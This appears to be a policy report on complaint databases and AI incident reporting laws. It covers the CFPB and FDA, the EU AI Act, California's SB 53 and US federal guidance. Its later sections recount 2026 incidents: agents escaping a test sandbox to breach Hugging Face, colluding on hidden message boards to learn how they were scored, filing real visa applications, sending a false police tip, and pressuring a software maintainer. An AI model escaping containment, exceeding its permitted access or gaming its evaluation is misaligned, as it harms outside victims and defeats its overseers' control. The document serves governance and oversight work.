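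Rival banks used the information too. *Learning from Peers* (Dou, Hung, She and Wang, 2024) found that after the release, rivals raised their mortgage approval rates more in places where the large banks had attracted more mortgage complaints. They also opened more branches there and were more likely to advertise jobs. The paper's abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Study finds CFPB complaint database affects mortgage approval rates*.

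The likely explanation is that the complaints helped rivals judge applicants. A bank that is new to a town doesn't know whether applicants come to it because the established banks sensibly refused them as poor risks. If the database shows that those banks have been treating customers badly, more of the applicants are probably good borrowers looking for a better lender. The effect was weaker where rivals already knew the market well or had other information about the large banks, which is what we would expect if they were learning from the complaints. A recovering local housing market might also have led rivals to expand in those places, but it wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

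### Why publicity works better with a regulator behind it

The banks that customers complained about also changed their lending. Mazur (2022), in *Are the Voices of Customers Louder When They Are Seen?*, compared banks in the same county between 2011 and 2016. After the complaints were published, banks with more complaints raised their mortgage approval rates relative to banks with fewer. The overall rise was only 0.07%, or about one extra loan for every 2,000 applicants if a bank had been approving 70% of applications. In low- and moderate-income areas the rise was 1.5%, or about one extra loan for every 100 applicants on the same assumption.

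An approval rate can go up just because weak applicants stop applying, and that may have happened here, since Dou and Roh found that applications fell. Mazur checked approvals and applications separately and reports that the main results hold. The banks also don't seem to have lowered their lending standards. There is some evidence, though, that they were catching up in areas they had neglected, and they might have done some of that without the database.

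Mazur attributes the banks' response to the threat of tougher supervision. Several agencies besides the CFPB supervise American banks, and the published complaints could make those agencies look as if they had missed something. Banks therefore had a reason to improve before the agencies became stricter. If this is right, the response should be strongest among banks with the most to fear from regulators.

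The results mostly fit. Lending in poorer areas rose more in states with stronger enforcement of consumer protection law. It also rose at banks that regulators had already penalised over consumer matters. It did not rise significantly at banks that only had an upcoming examination under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in the poorer areas they serve. But banks with both a past penalty and an upcoming examination responded more than those with a penalty alone. An examination apparently didn't worry a bank much unless it had been penalised before.

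States with strong enforcement may also have more active journalists and consumer groups, so Mazur's comparison doesn't fully isolate the regulator's effect. Still, it suggests that publishing reports can't replace enforcement. Borrowers can avoid a bad bank without help from officials, but the bank has less reason to change its lending if it expects officials to ignore the reports they publish.

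### The CFPB withdraws the narratives

On 14 August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing complaint narratives and the charts that helped people explore the data. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026), the Dodd-Frank Act requires the bureau to keep a complaint database, but the bureau chose to publish the narratives.

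The CFPB had decided to publish complaint narratives in 2015, after a public consultation that drew 137 substantive responses and about 30,000 letters. Under its *Disclosure of Consumer Complaint Narrative Data* (2015), a narrative went online only if the customer agreed and staff had removed personal details. The bureau reconsidered in 2018 and received nearly 26,000 comments, according to Reg Report's *Consumer bureau plans ‘enhanced data and context’ for consumer complaint database* (2019). It kept the narratives and changed the disclaimers. Its director at the time said that continued publication "empowers consumers and informs the public", according to American Banker's *CFPB complaint portal still alive, but with some changes*.

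By 2026 the CFPB had concluded that the narratives had little use and often caused confusion. It argued that they give only one side of a dispute, are unverified and unrepresentative of customers' experiences, sometimes describe nothing illegal, and needlessly harm companies' reputations. AFSA, a lenders' trade group, had pressed for the change. Its *The CFPB Addresses Database Flaw* (2026) argues that a single unverified story can follow a company for years and turn up in news coverage and lawsuits.

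Pluta, who led the team that built the database, disputes each reason. Companies could publish a response beside every narrative, a feature they had asked for. The bureau never claimed that its complaints were representative, and people manage to use online reviews, which aren't representative either. Pluta also objects that the bureau held no consultation this time.

Some objections to removing the narratives concern the other people who used them. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly Move*, Jacobs (2026) describes using them repeatedly as a ProPublica reporter, because people's frustration in their own words often pointed to a larger problem. In NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, a fair housing group says discrimination will become harder to prove. *CFPB's removal of customer complaint data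 is a major mistake* (Tal, 2026) calls the narratives a vital source of business intelligence, so some of the industry may miss them too.

Companies have to answer complaints whether or not the public can read them, so much of the relief consumers have received would probably have happened without the public database. A consumer campaigner quoted by NCLC goes too far in crediting the database with relief for nearly six million people.

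Complaints can still be useful evidence when taken together, though the CFPB is right that any single narrative may be unfair or false. Dou and Roh found that banks with more mortgage complaints per loan later faced more CFPB enforcement actions, paid larger settlements and had lower customer satisfaction scores from Consumer Reports, an independent product tester. Without dividing by the number of loans, the largest banks would nearly always look worst. The CFPB could have made its data less misleading by publishing that kind of rate.

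It is less clear how much effect the narratives themselves had. They didn't exist yet at the time of the 2013 release, so they can't have caused the effects that followed it. Those effects came from the kind of information that the bureau still publishes.

*Does the Disclosure of Consumer Complaints Reduce Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Lending Market?* (Li, 2024) offers the most direct evidence on publishing complaint narratives. Li compared two groups of banks before and after June 2015: those just large enough for the CFPB to publish complaints about them, and somewhat smaller ones. Minority borrowers had been paying 2.7 basis points more interest than white borrowers with similar credit risk (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). At the banks whose narratives became public, this difference fell by about 2.55 basis points. Minority applicants had also been 7.7 percentage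 points more likely to be refused a loan, and that gap narrowed by 1.6 points.

These results depend on the assumption that larger and smaller banks would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is hard to prove. Jou and colleagues also found that deposits were about 7% lower when all of a bank's complaints had public narratives than when none did, but that estimate has the same weaknesses as their others. Together the two studies give some reason to think the narratives mattered, and they don't support the claim that the narratives had little use.

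The public can still see the rest of the database. According to *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives*, from Cobalt Intelligence's newsletter for business lenders, 15 fields remain, including the company, the product, the problem and the company's response. The CFPB is moving the old narratives to an online reading room for records released under freedom of information law. It still reads new ones and shares complaints with other agencies. Researchers can therefore study past scandals, but a reporter can no longer read new narratives to find out why complaints about a lender doubled last month.

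### The device reports that were missing from MAUDE

The FDA warns users of MAUDE about the limits of its data, but for about two decades the database also left out a large share of device reports. Under a scheme called alternative summary reporting, the FDA let some manufacturers report well-known problems in periodic spreadsheets, and it kept those out of the public database. (The voluntary summary programme that began in 2018 is different, because its reports do appear in MAUDE.)

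In March 2019 Christina Jewett, a reporter at Kaiser Health News, revealed that companies had sent at least 1.1 million reports through the older scheme since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, MAUDE contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden files contained nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. The FDA ended the scheme in 2019 and released the old records, which covered about 5.7 million incidents going back to 1999.

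The FDA had a sensible reason to accept summaries, since reading every report of a familiar fault is a poor use of analysts' time. But it could have posted the summary spreadsheets online instead of hiding them. Because it didn't, a surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have found a reassuringly small number of reports and had no way to know that the count was wrong. An incomplete public database can mislead people more than a closed one, because they assume it is complete.

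After Jewett's investigation, the FDA wrote to doctors about stapler safety, and in 2021 it tightened its rules for staplers used inside the body. The agency had the reports before the investigation, so the timing suggests that publicity contributed to these changes, although the agency may already have been working toward them.

### Choices between secrecy and full publication

A regulator has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It can release totals, delay the release of reports, edit them, or show the originals only to researchers it has vetted.

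| Choice | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | Privacy, trade secrets and security details | Outsiders can't act on reports or see whether the regulator did |
| Totals without company names | Reporters' identities and companies' reputations | Customers can't avoid the worst companies |
| Delayed release | Time to repair a fault or finish an investigation | People who use the product in the meantime get no warning |
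| Edited narratives | Personal details and instructions an attacker could copy | Editing takes staff time and may remove what explains the harm |
| Access for vetted researchers | Most sensitive details, while allowing independent analysis | The public waits for findings, and the regulator may exclude its critics |
| Full publication | Outsiders' ability to check everything | Privacy, security and perhaps some honest reporting |

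The CFPB studies suggest that publishing reports without company names would lose most of the benefit. Borrowers couldn't tell which banks to avoid, and rivals couldn't tell whose customers were unhappy. Totals can still show that a type of harm is growing, which may be enough for a legislator deciding whether a law is needed.

Naming companies in public reports is riskier when the companies write the reports themselves. A bank can't stop a customer from complaining to the CFPB, but a device manufacturer has some control over what reaches the FDA. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 pump failures, and one reports 90 of them while the other reports 45. In a public database, the more honest company looks twice as dangerous, and its competitor can point this out to hospitals. This is a reason to check companies' files and penalise omissions, but it also explains why some laws keep companies'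 reports confidential. California's AI law SB 53, for example, exempts them from public records requests.

Publication delays can be short. The CFPB normally published a complaint once the company had responded or 15 days had passed. An open-ended delay is harder to justify, since a company can always say it is still investigating.

Redaction works well for names and account numbers but can remove too much. In one mortgage complaint that Li reproduces, the customer alleged racial discrimination, but a row of Xs replaced the customer's race in the published version. The CFPB also shortened or removed ZIP codes for areas with fewer than 20,000 people. That makes it harder to identify someone in a small town, but also harder to notice a lender mistreating people there.

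Vetted access can keep such details available to people with a good reason to see them. A researcher might study the full complaints under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the results. This suits questions that take months to answer, such as whether a lender discriminates, but is much less useful for warning people quickly about a fault. The regulator shouldn't be the only one to decide who qualifies, because some of the best research may be about the regulator's own mistakes.

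Security details are the strongest reason to withhold part of a report. If a company published the prompts a user had used to get its chatbot to write working malware, anyone who read them could try them. People who find flaws in ordinary software often tell the developer privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. This gives the developer time to repair the flaw and a reason to do it before the details become public.

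A fixed delay may not be enough for AI. The same prompts might work on other companies' models, and a developer can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so the regulator might have to withhold the prompts indefinitely. It could still publish the company's name, what the chatbot produced, how serious the harm was and whether the company says it has fixed the problem, since none of that would help an attacker much. The regulator should decide what to withhold, because a company could describe almost any embarrassing detail as a security risk.

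## What AI incident reporting laws require and how they handled the incidents of 2026

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots. California passed a reporting law that September, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect at the start of 2027.

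The EU and Californian laws had their first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents made by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps with little human involvement.

### Two reporting duties in the EU

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

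Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report every serious incident to a national authority. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the definition. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

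- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider has 2 days to report disrupted infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases. As the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, a reasonable likelihood that its system was to blame is enough, even without proof. This is close to the FDA's test for medical devices. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. The Act gives the national authority seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

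Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers of these models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission.

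A voluntary code of practice attaches specific deadlines to that phrase. Companies that sign it have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They also agree to send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These follow-up reports make it harder for a company to file a short, vague report and then provide nothing more.

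### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the requirements that high-risk systems must meet (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths*). It did not change the dates for the reporting duties, though some news coverage wrongly described the whole law as delayed.

| EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Reporting for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
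| Reporting for high-risk systems (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in products covered by certain EU product safety laws | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

This order causes two problems. The rules that define a high-risk system are in the same chapter as the postponed requirements, so a company could argue that Article 73 covers nothing until December 2027. The duty to keep logs is in that chapter too, so a provider might have to explain an incident next month even though the law hadn't required it to record what its system did.

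Even when the logging duty applies, it may not be enough for agents. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't require logs to record which tools an agent used or what it wrote to its memory. Companies must keep logs for at least six months, but an attacker who corrupts an agent slowly could go unnoticed for longer.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The full text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

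- someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

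A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. It must include a date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more "may" file an amended report. The reporting section does not require the developer to investigate the cause.

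SB 53 also has a gap in its penalties. Every frontier developer must report, but the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A small, well-funded company could train a very capable model and face no penalty under that section for failing to report.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). The shorter deadline won't help with incidents that the definition leaves out.

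### China's rules

China's interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, focus on content. A company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses its service to break the law. The measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China.

The Chinese measures do more than the Western laws for members of the public who complain. They require companies to provide a complaints channel, publish how long they will take to respond and tell people the result. The measures are partly meant for censorship, so they are a poor model for deciding what to report, but a law could require the same feedback for complaints about injuries or fraud.

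| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California SB 53 | China's interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Death or serious harm, disrupted infrastructure or breach of fundamental rights | Same definition | Death, injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | Illegal content or illegal use |
| Near misses | No | No | Only some cases of deception | No |
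| Internal use | Once the company puts the system into service | Disputed for unreleased models | Yes | No |
| Public channel | Complaints to national authorities | Complaints from companies that build on the model | Anyone can report to Cal OES | Complaints to the company or the authorities |
| Duty to investigate | Yes | Must report possible corrective measures | No | Must correct the model |
| Feedback | None specified | None specified | None from the state | Company must give the result |
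| Penalties | Set by each member state | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Warnings, orders and suspension |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let staff who work on these risks raise concerns anonymously, and to update them every month on what the company is doing in response. People who report the same danger to the state have no right to any response.

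In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a closed environment with limited internet access. According to OpenAI, quoted by DW, the models used a lot of computing power to find a way onto the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for help with the test. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice for days, according to OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026).

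Hugging Face, the victim, found the intrusion first, and did so independently, as DIGITAL SME, a European association of small technology companies, noted. Hugging Face reported the incident publicly, and the following week, on 21 July, OpenAI said its models were responsible (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*).

OpenAI then published a technical report and let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test.

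Hugging Face could not have discovered any of this from its own servers, so METR's access to OpenAI was valuable. But METR had no legal power to demand documents or question staff. It could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it, and its investigation was about the agents. An official investigator would also want to know when managers learned of the attack, what warnings they had received before it and why nobody stopped it sooner.

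### Why California's law did not apply

California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's wording largely explains why. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

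The clause on deception comes closest to applying. Agents that set up a secret message board when they are supposed to be isolated are arguably deceiving their developer to get around its controls. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, which isn't obviously the same as designing it to provoke an escape. But the deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't specify how to measure that. The developer judges this first, and it has an interest in finding no material increase.

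Under the FDA's rule for medical devices, unlike SB 53, reporting can depend on what a fault would be likely to do if it happened again. A drug pump that stops without hurting anyone is still reportable if the same fault would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone next time. Under a similar test, whether the break-in was reportable would depend on what might happen if the agents escaped again and attacked a hospital.

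Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has a way to combine related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, according to a comparison by Gomez and others cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). If the same model escaped ten times and each escape fell below the threshold, nobody would have to report any of them.

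### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which covers cybersecurity breaches, but lawyers still disagree about whether the Act itself required a report.

The first is harm. Fischer and Presta argue that the break-in may not be a "serious incident", because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The Commission has said in guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidance isn't binding. A lawyer could also argue that a hacked server is damaged property, but would have to show that the damage was serious.

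The second question is whether the Act covered the models. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. According to TNW, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. But DIGITAL SME points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved, was already available in Europe. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though that phrase fits a planned trial better than an accidental escape.

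*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. At least the second conclusion seems right. The best argument for a duty to report would not have applied if every model involved had been unreleased, and companies often run their most capable models internally before releasing them.

### How the AI Office responded

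Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, by 31 July. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August.

On 1 September the Commission said it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes these as a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests because the AI Office judged that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the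 companies monitor the use of their models.

A company can face a fine for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) says the office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

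These powers are much stronger than those SB 53 gives Cal OES, which can review reports and pass them on. The AI Office's enforcement unit had only 36 people when its powers began, TNW reported, and they have to handle incidents as well as enforce the rest of the rules on general-purpose AI.

### California sues

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Prosecutors didn't need a report under SB 53 to act, because Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made the incident public. They might never have learned of an equally serious attack if the victim hadn't noticed it.

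The lawsuit could also make other companies less candid. OpenAI published a technical report and gave METR access, and by mid-November it was a defendant. Hoefer (2026) warns in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to engineers trying to prevent the next incident. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but doesn't stop the state from using them against the company. The European Commission says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the FDA says much the same about device reports.

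This isn't a good reason to excuse OpenAI, because a safe harbour normally covers honest mistakes that the authority would not otherwise discover, and Hugging Face had already discovered this one. But a company that finds an escape in its own logs next year, one that nobody outside has noticed, may be less willing to report it after seeing what happened to OpenAI.

### Twenty visa applications and a false police tip

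In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted real visa applications to the US government. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. Hoefer reports that it filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

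Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, so the visa applications fall well below the thresholds in SB 53 and the EU AI Act. They are still worth knowing about because a model that uses a live government website in place of a broken test page could do the same with a bank's payment form.

Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police found out in early October. The police criticised the delay. SB 53's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers an incident, so Anthropic would have been on time under that rule despite the two months before it noticed.

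### When an evaluator is running the test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded agents taking 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people during ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. In one July test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

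*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute, after disclosing the incident, replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked, although it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Other developers would have learned from an incident report alone that the attack happened. The replay also rules out the explanation that the model attacked only because the person seemed fictional.

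SB 53 and Article 55 both put the duty to report on the developer, so neither requires an outside evaluator to report. If someone else is running the model, the developer may be the last to learn of an incident. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

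### Who brought the incidents to light

| Incident | How it came to light | What the company told authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI, July) | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July | Notified the EU AI Office |
| RubyGems (OpenAI, May) | Independent researchers revealed it in September | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September |
| German wiki (OpenAI, spring) | Outside researchers found it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | News reports conflict |
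| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | OpenAI discovered it | Emailed a general public inbox a month later |
| Visa applications (Anthropic, May and August) | Anthropic disclosed it in October | Told the US government |
| False police tip (Anthropic, July) | Anthropic detected it in late September | Told the police in early October |

Researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, and looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI says that the agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

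In the wiki case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language website for two months and used it to pass messages to each other, writing about 18,000 posts. TNW, citing Reuters, says the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the incident but would not say when. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report it. Both outlets cover statements from the Commission in September, so one may have misunderstood which incident a spokesperson meant. The Commission could settle this by publishing a list of the reports it receives, with dates.

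Outsiders uncovered three of the six incidents in the table, all involving OpenAI. Six incidents are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the table necessarily leaves out any that nobody found. Still, 300 posts a day for two months is a lot to miss, and a law that requires companies to report the incidents they discover does little if they don't look for them. Automated monitoring may not be enough either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

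### The US federal response

In October 2026, President Trump's administration set up a White House AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of all kinds). After Anthropic's disclosures, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that refused.

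At its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents that happen while companies train and test advanced AI agents. The three were NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (National Security Agency).

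The guidance defines a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator had set. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. On Hoefer's reading, the visa applications look like a control incident, and the Hugging Face break-in fits the definition at least as well. The guidance treats it as a different kind of event if an outside attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ, although it may take an investigation to tell which kind occurred.

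The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and sets up channels for reporting near misses to the three agencies. The steps it recommends to companies are to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. These steps are much closer to what aviation and device regulators ask for than anything in SB 53, but companies don't have to follow them.

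Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's admission. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report incidents within 72 hours. Losing control of a model would count as an incident even if it hurt nobody, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify.

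The bill also has weaknesses. It would replace the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois, but it would give the new federal office no funding and no power to demand documents when a report looks incomplete. It would not protect employees who report their own company. The bill had not become law at the end of November.

### What the authorities are known to have received

Cal OES has a secure portal through which developers and the public can report critical safety incidents in confidence. Its page on SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no figures for reports received, reviewed or acted on. The law requires the office to review reports from developers but only allows it to review those from the public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has read a report from a member of the public.

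From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals, covering only the incidents it has reviewed. If the total is zero or one, it will be hard to know whether nothing happened, whether companies decided that nothing qualified, or whether they failed to report.

More is known about the AI Office, mostly because journalists asked. It received OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident but had received none on the RubyGems one by mid-September. Its only known follow-up so far has been to request information. None of the coverage of these incidents describes a fine, an order to correct a model or a forced withdrawal. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, though, and the FDA and NHTSA have taken longer over simpler cases.

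### What volunteer databases can and cannot do

Two public databases collect AI incidents but have no legal power. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which accepts alleged harms and near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which takes its cases from news reports.

Both can include events that the law leaves out. Researchers can search them for free, and a developer can check whether another company's agent has already made the same mistake. The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. The 55% rise could reflect more use of AI, more press coverage or more volunteers, as well as more harm.

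The OECD monitor's treatment of the Hugging Face break-in shows the limits of relying on news reports. The monitor has at least three entries for the break-in, so someone counting entries would count it at least three times. Each entry has a summary written by AI. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, says that the agents stole no customer data. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), from a week later, says that they took data and breached four other platforms too. Both could be true if the stolen data didn't belong to customers, but a reader can't tell from the summaries.

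An editor could merge those entries in a few minutes. The missing facts are harder to fix, because a volunteer can't require OpenAI to hand over its logs. The databases also depend on somebody making an incident public, so the visa applications could not have appeared in either one until Anthropic chose to disclose them.

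## Requirements for a mandatory AI incident reporting regime

Most of the AI incidents of 2026 became public because a victim noticed a problem, a researcher investigated or a company chose to disclose what had happened. A reporting law should make disclosure less dependent on luck. The main proposals agree on much of what such a law needs, but they differ on how to treat near misses and which companies to cover.

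### The main proposals

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the think tank in September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it.
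5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, wants a narrower reporting duty. Its brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argues that broad definitions would hide serious reports among trivial ones, and that voluntary channels suit near misses better. The Forum's members have an interest in a narrow duty because they would have to file the reports, but the British fraud backlog shows that the worry about volume is reasonable.

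*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, goes further than GovAI. It argues that a law can't deal with agents if it selects models by the computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang would consider how independently an agent acts, which tools it has and where people use it. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration from June 2026 in which AI models that anyone can download powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. The developer of a downloaded model can't watch what it does on other people's computers.

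CSET proposes a mix of compulsory, voluntary and public reporting, all using one standard format. Wei and Heim set out seven choices for anyone building a reporting system, but don't recommend a single design. The choices are the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, whether it covers safety, security or rights, how close to harm an event must come to be reported, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report is made.

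Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to carry out an existing law, California's SB 53. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules, and lists triage among the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years. If the law is meant to produce evidence, it can't do so when nobody reads the reports.

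### Where the comparison with devices, banks and fraud breaks down

Unlike a drug pump, which has one manufacturer and a known use, one AI model can run inside a tutoring app, a bank's help desk and a programming tool at the same time. The bank's customers may not know whose model gave them bad advice, and the three companies could each get a few odd complaints without realising that the cause is the same.

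An AI failure can be harder to reproduce than a pump failure because a model may answer the same request differently each time. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. An engineer who repeats the scenario 300 times has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of never seeing the behaviour, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

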